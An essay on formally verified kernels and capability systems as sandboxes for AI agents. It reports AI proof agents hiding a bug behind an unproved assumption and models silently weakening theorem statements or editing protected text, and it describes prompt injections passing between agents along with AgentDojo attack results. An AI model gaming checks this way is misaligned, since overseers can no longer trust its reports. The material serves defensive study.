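Code can implement its specification correctly and still leak secrets. For example, if the specification lets the kernel return any unused number, code that chooses the number based on a secret still meets the specification. Murray and colleagues therefore had to make the specification more definite wherever it left open a choice that programs could observe.

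They also found leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. seL4 destroys an object when the last capability to it is deleted, so a component might delete its own capability to learn whether another partition still held one. This is another shared counter, one that counts references. The theorem requires whoever sets up the system to store a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, in a place no partition can reach, so that a partition can never delete the last one.

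Another proof shows that the machine code does what the C code does, which removes the compiler from the TCB. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced this result for RISC-V, the first 64-bit architecture to have it. The security theorems apply only if the system starts in a state that matches the policy. For some configurations, a verified program reads a description of which components should hold which capabilities and sets up the machine accordingly.

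Few configurations have the whole chain of proofs. The table below draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and, for the machine code, on Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. The "fast path" is an optimised route through the kernel for common operations.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
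| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, fast path in progress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | In progress | Not yet | Not yet |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without fast path | No | No | No |

Nearly all cloud servers use one of the last two kinds of processor, for which neither security theorem is finished. The confidentiality theorem also assumes a single processor core.

### What the seL4 theorems take for granted

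The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, and people have reviewed this code manually. Part of the argument about how the kernel uses its own memory depends on human judgement, because the proof checker cannot confirm that the developers listed every necessary condition.

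The 1981 ban on DMA remains in a milder form. Devices that access memory directly must be absent or must not misbehave, since they could overwrite the kernel. The Foundation advises verifying these devices' drivers. Many processors have an IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but no verified configuration accounts for it. The invoice reader needs a network connection to reach its model, and modern network cards generally use DMA, so the card and its driver become part of the TCB.

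Murray and colleagues' theorem adds restrictions on how the system runs. Only the timer may interrupt the processor, so drivers must poll their devices. The channels between partitions must stay fixed, because removing a one-way channel sends a signal in both directions. An invoice pipeline with three permanent agents could meet these restrictions more easily than a coding agent that starts and stops helpers all day.

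The theorem also does not cover timing. The model does not describe in detail how long operations take, so a program may still gain information from delays. The Foundation says that the hardware has channels missing from the model, and that the confidentiality result holds only for the channels in it. Functional correctness and integrity do not depend on the model including every channel.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

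Amazon Web Services (AWS) has brought the separation kernel to a commercial cloud. Its virtual machine rental service, EC2, runs on the Nitro hypervisor, which also handles device drivers and business logic. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, these additional functions made correctness much harder to prove, so engineers moved the isolation logic into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and reduced the privileges of the rest. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it must send any operation that touches a guest's state through the engine, which checks the request first. The engine is always on for machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor.

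This design addresses the kind of failure behind PwnEscape, where a fault in the host's network code exposed host memory to a guest. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the other parts of the hypervisor have no direct access to customers' workloads. An attacker who took over those parts would still be subject to the engine's checks.

The proofs show that each operation they cover meets its specification, always finishes, and causes no memory errors or other runtime errors. Under the integrity theorem, operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of any other.

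For confidentiality, AWS uses a form of noninterference. Two states are indistinguishable to an observer if everything the observer can see is the same in both. Every step must keep indistinguishable states indistinguishable. Amazon Science gives the example of two machines whose public registers match but whose private registers differ. Both run a program that checks the private register and, depending on its value, writes 1 to the public one. The public registers now differ, so the observer has learned something about the private values.

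A separation theorem is only as strong as its definition of the observer, since an observer who can see almost nothing will never learn a secret. At a 2026 conference on theorem proving, Chong, Dockins and colleagues described their observer as "expansive" and able to monitor the system's actions. They also allow declassification, in which a guest deliberately releases some information. Their theorem is that the observer learns nothing about a guest's private state beyond what the permitted releases reveal. To judge how much protection that gives, a customer needs the list of permitted releases as well as the theorem.

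The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan (2025) announced the work in *Nitro Isolation Engine* and wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". When the product became generally available, Saidi described the proofs as covering only the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues also list power management and part of the handling of memory faults as covered, and leave attached-device management and the virtual interrupt controller for future work.

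The AWS proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The compiler therefore stays in the TCB, unlike on seL4's two best-covered architectures. However, the engine runs on chips with 192 cores, and Mulligan reports separate proofs about the locks that coordinate work between the cores.

Much of the cloud lies outside these theorems. They don't cover the separate cards that handle storage and networking, or the security chip that guards against unauthorised changes to firmware, which Wilson (2026) describes in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*. They also don't cover the customer's own operating system, scaffold and agents. To deal with some timing leaks, AWS never lets customers share processor cores or the caches inside them, according to its documentation. This is a sensible precaution, but it isn't part of the proof. Wilson's slides also mention Firecracker, the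 microVM software behind several agent sandboxes, as a product of the same "security-first approach", but the engine's theorems don't extend to it.

A proof about well-known software may also not cover the version that companies run. *Formalization of security* lists machine-checked proofs of confidentiality and integrity for a model of KVM, but the flaw behind the DigitalOcean leak was in KVM as deployed.

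### Where the bugs in verified systems were

Testing verified systems is one way to learn how much such proofs are worth in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose developers had published machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several servers and must keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late or out of order. The team read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs. Several of the bugs caused servers to crash or return wrong data.

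None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, although the team searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Their review of known bugs in unverified systems, including mature ones, turned up many of that kind. What they found instead was this:

| Location | Bugs | Example of an assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified part and the operating system or network | 11 | A single read from a connection returns the whole request |
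| Verification tools | 3 | The checker reports success only if the proof succeeded |
| Specification | 2 | The specification requires each request to take effect exactly once |

The proofs therefore worked as intended, and the remaining errors were outside what they covered. The sample is small, with 16 bugs in three research prototypes, none of which is a kernel. Fonseca and colleagues also did not search the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so the table probably understates the faults there.

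seL4's own record is similar, though. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in unverified configurations, such as the one for several processor cores. Even in the verified configurations they found small defects in every class of code that the proofs take on trust. The Foundation is reporting on its own kernel, but it has no obvious reason to invent those.

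Defenders of verification reply that assumptions can be checked once they are written down. The Foundation argues that with an exhaustive list of assumptions, people have to trust only a few small, specific pieces of a system instead of many thousands of lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues' results support this. The faulty interface code was typically only a few hundred lines long, and their testing toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

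The reply is strongest for narrow assumptions. Someone can inspect a server and establish whether any device uses DMA, but it is much harder to check that the hardware matches the model. Murray and colleagues imagine seL4 moved to a processor with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears when it switches partitions. The proof might still go through, even though one partition could leave messages in them for another. This formally breaks the hardware assumption, but that assumption is so broad that listing it would not have told anyone where to look. Some of the bugs in the 2017 study also came from things nobody had listed, such as resources that the verified code used implicitly. A list therefore helps a great deal, but someone still has to check it for omissions.

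### An agent in a verified partition

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a prototype accounts-payable team, much like the invoice pipeline, with each agent and tool in its own isolated domain. The prototype ran on an emulated 64-bit Arm machine, so the security theorems don't currently cover it. Suppose the theorems did cover it, and every assumption held.

The theorems would then apply to any agent, because the proof assumes that everything outside the kernel is hostile and does not depend on which program runs in a partition. The company could replace the reader's model without redoing the proof. The new model could still change only the state that its capabilities covered and learn only what the declared channels carried. For example, it could not edit the bank's records or, except possibly through timing, find out how many invoices the merger lawyers had sent.

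One of the declared channels leads out of the machine. Alhindi's agents reach their model through a relay on the host, outside seL4, which forwards each conversation to the model and returns the reply. The kernel can ensure that an agent has no other route out, but the theorem doesn't cover who reads the conversation or changes the reply at the other end.

The theorems hold for every possible agent, so a partition satisfies them whether its checker is careful or approves everything. Alhindi acknowledges that the agent responsible for approvals can approve a false invoice without any capability check detecting it. An instruction hidden in an email can also travel from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator, because each is allowed to send text to the next and the kernel does not inspect that text.

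## What verification costs and how much it covers

Kernel developers proved so little about the software outside the kernel because, until recently, proving anything about even a small kernel took years of expert work.

### The price of seL4

The original seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof of functional correctness covered 7,500 lines of the C and took 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 27 for each line of verified code. People wrote the script by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it.

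The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. In a 2026 article for *IEEE Reliability Magazine*, Gernot Heiser puts the proof of the kernel itself at 11 person-years, five times the roughly 2.2 the team had spent designing and writing the kernel. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the code before work on the C proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144.

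Heiser argues that 11 person-years is no more than developers spend on high-assurance software using traditional methods, which provide no guarantees. But he accepts that the effort makes sense only for software that many systems will reuse. seL4's proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, as the developers extended them to more processors and added security theorems. The seL4 Foundation now counts 10,000 lines of verified code, so there are more than 100 lines of proof for each line of code.

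Amazon's proofs are growing too. In December 2025, Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine. At the 2026 theorem-proving conference, Becker, Chong and colleagues reported about 330,000, an increase of 27%. Neither report gives the size of the engine's own code, so the ratio of models and proofs to code can't be calculated. Verification also took effort in the design, since the engineers planned for it from the first line and wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust that they could reason about formally.

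### What a change costs

Someone has to repair the proof whenever the kernel changes, and the size of the change doesn't reliably predict how much work that takes. During seL4's development, the team added a system call that bundled several existing ones, which took a day to write and less than a week to verify. A new kind of capability, which lets a program reply to a caller once, changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke properties that many other proofs relied on.

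An invariant is a fact about a system that holds before and after every operation. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes a redesign of the microkernel's scheduler that removed some long delays. The redesign added one invariant, that every thread in the queue of ready threads can run, and proving the new version correct took nine person-months. Two other improvements from the same round of work were still unverified at publication.

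Moving the proofs to another processor can be harder still. The seL4 Foundation's list of configurations showed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm as unfinished, but Ryan Barry of the verification company Proofcraft reports in the abstracts of the seL4 Summit (2026) that his team has recently extended them to that architecture. The team needed new proof techniques because virtual processors and floating-point units keep data in physical registers, where it may remain when the kernel switches from one program to another. Murray and colleagues imagined a similar danger in 2013, in which data left in registers carries messages between partitions.

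### Why the verified part stays small

According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, mainly because every operation has to preserve every invariant. Doubling the number of operations and invariants from ten each to twenty each raises the number of combinations to check from 100 to 400. Splitting a specification of size n into k independent modules would reduce the effort from n² to k(n/k)², or n²/k. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, since the separate specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original, and the functions of a minimal kernel depend heavily on one another.

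A conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times longer, verifying it would take a million times as much effort under the square law. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it shows why designers of verified systems began by taking things out of the kernel. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it leaves out so much.

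LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, tries to keep the components that seL4 doesn't provide small enough to verify later. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same device. When nobody has written a simple driver, LionsOS can run the Linux one in a separate virtual machine. This limits the damage the driver can do, but a large body of unverified code still handles the traffic.

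Verifying a driver also requires a precise description of the device. At the seL4 Summit, Gus O'Hanley of Galois reported verifying an existing Ethernet driver against a device model his team reconstructed from a datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney, who works on the same problem, warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete.

Because proofs need repair when the code changes, verification best suits parts that rarely change. Memory protection is a good candidate because a kernel can do it the same way for a decade. An agent's permissions change too often. The invoice company adds suppliers every week and its developers may connect a new tool at any time, so they can't wait nine months for a proof each time. A verified kernel therefore enforces whatever permissions its configuration contains, and a person has to get that configuration right.

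### The verified core and the rest of the sandbox

Against 20 million lines of Linux code, seL4's 10,000 verified lines amount to 0.05%, though Linux also does much more. A fairer question is which parts the invoice company would still have to trust if it moved the reader to a verified kernel:

| Part | What it has to get right | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Keep the reader's memory and channels apart from the others' | Proof, in some configurations |
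| Start-up code and assembly | Hand over the machine in the expected state | Manual review |
| Network card and driver | Leave other components' memory alone | Testing |
| Egress proxy | Send traffic only to permitted destinations | Testing |
| Scaffold | Run only the tools on the reader's list | Testing |
| Permissions | Give the reader what it needs and no more | Someone's judgement |

The reader's PDF library probably needs Linux, so the company would run a Linux guest on top of the verified kernel. That guest is outside the TCB for the claim that the reader can't alter the payer's memory, but inside it for any claim that the reader copies account numbers correctly.

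A verified isolation layer is meant to prevent some of the kinds of sandbox failure seen in 2026, such as PwnEscape and the KVM flaw at DigitalOcean. It would not have stopped that year's faulty proxies and firewalls from letting data out, because it would not have changed which traffic those programs allowed.

### A kernel verified by AI agents

The cost of proof fell sharply in 2026. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. They published the first version in September and a stronger one in October. AI agents running in Claude Code wrote the proofs.

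The main theorem is about the compiled kernel, so the compiler is not in the trusted computing base (TCB). Under the theorem, the kernel keeps its invariants in whatever order eight processor cores, the devices and the interrupts act, and even if the power fails at any moment. These invariants imply that processes cannot corrupt the kernel or one another's memory. A further theorem covers some ordinary programs. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors.

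In some respects this goes further than seL4, whose confidentiality theorem assumes a single core and whose proofs assume that devices with direct memory access behave correctly. But xv6 has no proof of noninterference, so no theorem rules out the reader for ordinary suppliers learning how many invoices the merger lawyers had sent. The xv6 theorem also does not guarantee progress, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it.

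The October version includes a sandbox for unverified programs. A program inside it can modify only the files it inherited already open. It keeps access to the console, where it could print a convincing imitation of the system's own prompt. The theorem therefore allows any console output from the moment such a program starts until the machine restarts. An agent that can talk to its user could also imitate the system's messages.

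The work took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is less than seven person-months. They typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, and many just told an agent to finish a particular proof. The agents ran for 2,153 hours. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including rented servers, but a flat subscription price is a poor guide to the cost of processing 174 billion input tokens.

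The agents wrote far more proof per line of code than people had:

| Proof | Lines of code | Lines of proof and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, original correctness proof | 7,500 | 200,000 | 27 |
| seL4, all proofs in 2026 | about 10,000 | over 1,000,000 | over 100 |
| xv6, the part specific to the kernel | 6,657 | 725,000 | 109 |
| xv6, everything the agents wrote | 6,657 | 1,270,000 | 190 |
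| Nitro Isolation Engine | not given | 330,000 | unknown |

The proofs in these rows establish different things, and the last xv6 figure includes proofs about user programs whose code is not counted in the 6,657 lines. Still, the number of lines in a proof is clearly no longer a useful measure of labour. The agents' proofs spell out steps that human experts would have left to automation, partly because the longer versions check faster. A proof checker called Rocq verifies the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

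Repairing proofs also takes less work than it used to. The researchers adapted the proof to 26 new versions of xv6. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, after the code gained a check that changed a specification. Most of the updates only moved addresses, so this work isn't comparable to redesigning seL4's scheduler. But re-proving a kernel after every recompilation would have been infeasible with the effort that proofs used to require.

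The proof also exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten of them in the kernel. One bug could have caused a newly loaded program to run instructions from an earlier process, because the kernel did not clear them from the processor's cache.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who could build on decades of other people's tools, and xv6 is a teaching system, so a company without such expertise should not expect the same cost. But other projects suggest that the result was not a fluke. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of nearly 1.5 million per library.

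Researchers have also tried using AI to write proofs for seL4 itself. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes AutoReal, which takes a theorem from the seL4 project, together with the facts already proved around it, and writes a proof for Isabelle to check. AutoReal is meant to reduce the manual work of writing new proofs and repairing existing ones.

If this continues, libraries, drivers and proxies may no longer take too much work to verify. A proof about the library that opens PDF attachments for the invoice reader would remove a real risk.

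### The cost of deciding what to prove

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed such a mismatch in the proof that files survive a crash. Towards the end of the project, they asked an agent to file away all the finished work, and it answered that this proof was not finished. The theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover the disk as the crash had left it. The project notes recorded this, but among so many irrelevant details that neither researcher had read that far.

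Agents also changed the problem when they got stuck. One agent, faced with a buggy function, altered the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption that hid the bug. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes similar behaviour in another project, where a model silently weakened statements to make them easier to prove.

*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a small test where models tried to repair 12 broken proofs under several workflows. Isabelle accepted 144 of the final attempts, but six of those had changed text that the models were not supposed to touch. All six came from workflows that let the model edit the whole file. Least privilege worked on the provers as well. When models could edit only the body of the proof, they never changed protected text, and they produced 29 valid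 repairs out of 36, against 31 with full access. The xv6 researchers had already used much the same remedy, putting specifications and proofs in separate files.

People therefore still have to review the statement and every definition it uses. For the theorem about xv6's console, that means about 4,600 lines, plus 21,000 lines that describe the RISC-V processor. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar amount for the messaging protocol Signal, with 6.5 million lines of AI-written proof that depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. Many projects can share a processor model and the work of checking it. That work is needed, because when the xv6 researchers compared their model with a hardware board, an emulator and a simulated processor, 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. One was serious: the model's disk carried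 out requests strictly in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them.

The agents were also worst at writing good specifications. When they worked on the file system without guidance, they described files in terms of individual disk blocks, and the proofs grew too large for them to finish. The researchers had to make them introduce concepts such as "file" and "directory". Several times an agent made no progress for days because its instructions were too vague, and the researchers understood the problem properly only after watching it fail. This work is easier when a specification already exists. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert, a verified C compiler that came with its specification, to another proof system in six weeks.

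An invoice pipeline has no such specification to inherit. If the company wanted a proof that the payer pays only invoices that match an order, an agent might find it overnight, but someone in the accounts department would first have to define a match. They would have to decide whether an invoice matches if it covers a partial delivery, differs by a rounding error, or bills for the same goods again under a new number.

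### Proofs about permissions and skills

Some researchers have recently tried to prove properties of the layer above the kernel, where developers decide what an agent may do. In the accounts-payable prototype, Alhindi analyses the authority of the whole team of agents from the same specification that seL4 enforces, so nobody has to keep a separate diagram of the permissions up to date. The analysis works only because the team's structure is fixed.

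Long-running agents ask for new permissions as they work. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes a method from NVIDIA's OpenShell project that translates a permission policy into logical formulas so that an automatic solver can check proposed changes. If the invoice reader asked for access to another server, a solver could check whether the new policy would permit any request outside the company's limits. The solver considers everything the formulas allow, including requests permitted by a combination of rules that a person reading the policy might overlook. The check covers only the policy, so a proxy with a bug can still misapply a policy that passed.

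Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, tackles skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Each skill comes with a list D of the kinds of action it needs, such as reading files or sending network traffic. Metere calls these "capabilities", but they are only labels, not the unforgeable references that seL4 uses. The goal is containment:

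Π(τ) ⊆ D

Here τ is the record of everything the model requests and the scripts do in a session, and Π(τ) is the set of labels that appear in it. Metere combines three checks:

- A program analyses each script without running it and works out every kind of action it could take. If it can't tell, it has to assume the worst.
- A type checker examines each tool call and rejects any whose label is not in D.
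- A solver searches all sequences of calls up to a fixed length for a violation. With ten labels and eight calls, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences.

The method assumes almost nothing about the model, which Metere treats as an adversary that may request anything the interface can express. The method therefore suits a misaligned model as well as a hijacked one. Taken literally, though, the definition of containment is too strict for such a model. The record includes refused requests, so a model could break containment just by requesting something that is not on the list. The checks can realistically ensure only that no unlisted kind of action is carried out.

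Even that depends on the runtime intercepting every tool call before it takes effect, which is again Anderson's requirement of complete mediation. Metere's own implementation has 53 unit tests but no proof. *Right to History* (2026) also lacks machine-checked verification, which it leaves for later. It treats agents as untrusted but assumes that the code of its "kernel", the program that checks and logs their actions, is correct.

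Metere also claims that the type checker limits how much a hostile model can leak in one call to log₂(|D| + 1) bits, which is about 3.5 bits for ten labels. The formula counts only the choice of label. A permitted call to send an email also has a recipient and a body, and the body could contain the whole supplier list. Preventing that would require tracking the data as well as the kind of action, which is the purpose of information-flow control.

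## Capabilities: authority that has to be handed over

In most operating systems, a program gets its permissions from the user who started it, so it can open any file that user can open. In seL4, a program's permissions are the capabilities it holds, and it has to be given each one.

### Access lists and capability lists

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) describes a system in which every process has its own list of capabilities. Each capability names one object, such as a segment of memory or a directory, and specifies what the holder may do with it. The process can act only on the objects in its list, and it can't write new entries itself.

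The more common arrangement is an access control list, which is stored with the object and names everyone who may use it. Both kinds of list can describe the invoice pipeline:

| | Mailbox | Orders and supplier list | Bank connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | read | | |
| Checker | | read | |
| Payer | | | pay |

An access control list is a column of this table, and a capability list is a row. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue against the common conclusion that the two are equivalent, because the table is only a snapshot and leaves out how programs refer to objects and how permissions change.

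Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* shows the difference with two Unix commands that each copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives cp two file names, and cp has to open the files itself. The user might have typed any names, so cp needs permission to open every file that the user can open. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files and passes them to cat already open. This means cat needs no other access to do its job, although Unix still gives it all of the user's permissions.

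The permissions that cp relies on are ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting any particular grant. Miller and colleagues compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. A coding agent that runs under an employee's account has a great deal of this authority. Its model only has to name a file, and the kernel checks whether the employee may open it, not whether the task requires it. An open file, by contrast, is very nearly a capability, because the same reference identifies the file and grants access to it. Separating names from permissions also makes it easier to trick a program into misusing its authority, which is called the confused deputy problem.

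Access control lists usually name user accounts, because an administrator has to know who is on the list. Capabilities can belong to a single running program. If the invoice company starts two readers under one account, an access control list gives both access to the same mailboxes, but capabilities can give each reader access to its own mailboxes.

### Passing capabilities on and taking them back

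A capability is useful only if nobody can forge it. seL4 keeps capabilities in memory that no program can reach, and a program refers to each capability by its position in the program's own list. A program can't gain authority by guessing positions, because an empty position grants none.

Software spread over several machines can't rely on one kernel, but it can use cryptographic signatures. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes an authorization layer that requires a signed token for every tool call. A policy engine issues the token, and a gateway in front of the tool verifies it. Because a token is only a string of characters and could end up in a log or a prompt, the gateway also checks that the token was issued to the agent presenting it.

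Suppose the checker starts a helper to look into a disputed invoice and wants it to read one contract. To delegate this access, the checker needs both a capability for the contract and one that lets it send messages to the helper. Miller and Shapiro's rule is that "only connectivity begets connectivity", so two components can never gain access to each other if no chain of capabilities connects them.

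The checker may want to give the helper less access than it has itself, which is attenuation. One method is to put a small program in front of the object. The company could, for example, write a program that forwards payments of up to €5,000 to the bank, and give the payer a capability for that program instead of one for the bank. AGENTCAP attenuates the token itself, under this rule:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

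The primed letters describe the new token, and the unprimed letters describe its parent. The action is a, the resource is r, the number of calls allowed is b, the expiry time is e, and d is the number of times the authority may still be passed on. If the payer's token allows ten payments until noon and has d = 2, the payer can give an assistant a token for three payments until 11:30 with d = 1. The assistant can then pass on a token with d = 0, whose holder cannot pass the authority any further. Before each call, the gateway checks the whole chain of tokens back to the policy engine's signature.

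This rule limits how often and for how long an agent may act but leaves the action and resource unchanged, so the payer can't use it to narrow "pay suppliers" to "pay this supplier". The rule also compares each token only with its parent, so the payer could issue two tokens for ten payments each unless the gateway counted them together.

Revocation can use an intermediary too, as David Redell showed in 1974. Suppose an outside auditor's agent needs the payment records for a week. The company creates a forwarder that passes requests to the records and gives the agent a capability for the forwarder, but keeps the ability to turn the forwarder off. When the company does so after a week, the agent still has its capability, but it no longer gives access to the records. Any copies the agent gave to others stop working at the same moment.

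### Permission and authority

The reader has no capability for the bank, but it can still cause a payment by filing a convincing record, which the checker approves and the payer then pays. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has authority to read the file without permission.

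The table above shows every permission in the pipeline, but not the reader's authority, which also depends on how the checker and the payer behave. If they might do anything, the reader might be able to have the company's money sent anywhere. If the checker reliably rejects any account number that isn't on the supplier list, the reader can only trigger payments to known accounts. Relying on the checker in this way adds it to the trusted computing base (TCB), so a few lines of ordinary code, rather than a language model, should compare the account numbers.

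The distinction also affects audits. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a security officer should be able to list everyone with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro point out that such a list would omit anyone who uses a forwarder. If the invoice company's security officer listed the components that held a capability for the payment records, the auditor's agent would be missing, because it reaches the records through a forwarder that lets the company revoke its access.

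### The classic objections

W. E. Boebert argued in 1984 that a pure capability system could not enforce military secrecy rules, under which nobody may read above their clearance or write below it. Miller and colleagues retell the argument, which also applies to the company's two readers. The merger lawyers' reader may read the ordinary reader's folder but not write to it. The ordinary reader stores a copy of its own capability to write to the folder inside that folder. The lawyers' reader finds the copy and can then write the lawyers' secrets where the ordinary reader will see them.

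The attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Nearly all capability systems distinguish the two, so permission to read data from a folder doesn't include permission to take capabilities out of it. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's result holds for systems that can't distinguish them, such as those in which a capability is just a string of bits. Miller and Shapiro also show how to build a one-way link using a small program that stores one whole number, which one side can only write and the other can only read. Boebert later described the 1984 paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

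Separating data from capabilities is useful for agents because their models exchange text. On a kernel like seL4, no text that the reader writes in an invoice record can act as a capability for the bank, although the text can still contain a false account number.

A broader objection was that capability systems can't confine a hostile program, because anyone who can use a capability can also give it away. The reply is again that giving it away requires a capability for the recipient. Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you distrust. It might get the sums wrong, but you can see that no wires come out of it. Similarly, the company could start its own copy of a PDF converter with a capability for one document and nothing else, and know that the converter had no way to send the document anywhere. This works only for programs that the company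 starts itself. A converter on the vendor's website or a model on a provider's servers may already have other connections. Miller and Shapiro's argument also doesn't cover covert channels.

In 2000, Jonathan Shapiro and Samuel Weber gave a formal proof based on the capability operating system EROS. According to Miller and colleagues, it shows that any system that separately controls the transfer of data and of capabilities can enforce both confinement and the secrecy rule. The proof covers the mechanism but not the EROS implementation. Shapiro wrote in lecture slides in 2004 that nobody had verified that implementation, or would.

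The access a capability provides can be revoked, even though the holder keeps the capability itself. Critics also said that capabilities made revocation infeasible, and some still said so in 2001, long after Redell had described forwarders.

In a mailing-list message about the 2003 paper, Peter Gutmann (2015) objected that anyone can "demolish" a myth by choosing examples carefully and offering solutions that need not work in practice. This seems unfair in the case of forwarders, which working systems such as CAP-III used, but it has some force as a comment on capabilities in general. Alhindi acknowledges that few capability systems have been widely adopted, and cites studies in which developers understood the idea but struggled to apply it in code.

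Several less radical designs add capabilities to existing technology. Capsicum adds them to Unix processes, and CHERI builds them into the processor. WASI, the standard system interface for WebAssembly modules, gives a module references to particular folders instead of letting it open any path.

### A team of agents on seL4

Alhindi's accounts-payable prototype is the most complete attempt so far to run agents on a capability kernel. A coordinator talks to the user and divides the work among three agents, which handle invoices, approvals and payments. The invoice agent gets the invoices from a fifth agent, the email agent, which is the only one that can read suppliers' email. The five tools are the inbox, the company's records, a calculator, a ledger and the bank. Each agent and tool runs in its own protection domain, a single program with its own memory and capabilities. A domain starts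 without access to any other.

An agent calls a tool through a channel. The kernel checks that the agent holds a capability for the channel, then switches to the tool. The bank has four functions, each with its own channels. The approval agent can reach only the function that approves payments, and the payment agent cannot approve payments, so neither can make a payment alone. The email agent has a channel only to the inbox.

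The kernel also identifies the caller to the tool. Each channel capability carries a number called a badge, which is fixed when the capability is created. The kernel delivers the badge with every call, and the caller can't change it. When the bank records who approved a payment, it uses the badge and ignores any name in the message.

Agents need a different way to give each other work, because a tool call makes the caller wait and an agent may take minutes to finish. Two agents that work together share a pair of memory regions. Each agent can write to one region and only read the other, so both know who wrote what. If an agent tries to write anywhere else, a fault stops it, and a supervisor program leaves it stopped while the others continue.

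Processor time is also a capability. Each agent has a budget of 20 milliseconds per scheduling period. The tools have no budget of their own and run on the calling agent's, so a hijacked agent that floods the bank with requests uses up only its own time.

The finished system has 22 domains. Eleven are the five agents, the five tools and the supervisor, and the rest are drivers and network software. Between them, the domains have 43 channels and 74 memory regions, and the automatically generated list of capabilities is 60,207 lines long. Developers write a much shorter policy file, and a program generates the system from it.

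### What the capabilities stopped

Alhindi tested the approach on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a task in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instruction in the data its tools return. The test used 249 attack cases from the banking and Slack parts of the benchmark, and 37 tasks without an attack. Each ran three times with gpt-4o-mini.

Only the agent ran on seL4. AgentDojo's simulated world stayed on the host, and each function in it had its own channel. In one configuration the agent had channels for all the functions, and in the other it had channels only for those in AgentDojo's reference solution to the task. The model's prompt listed every function in both configurations, so a fooled model could still try to use a function for which the agent had no channel.

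| | All functions | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

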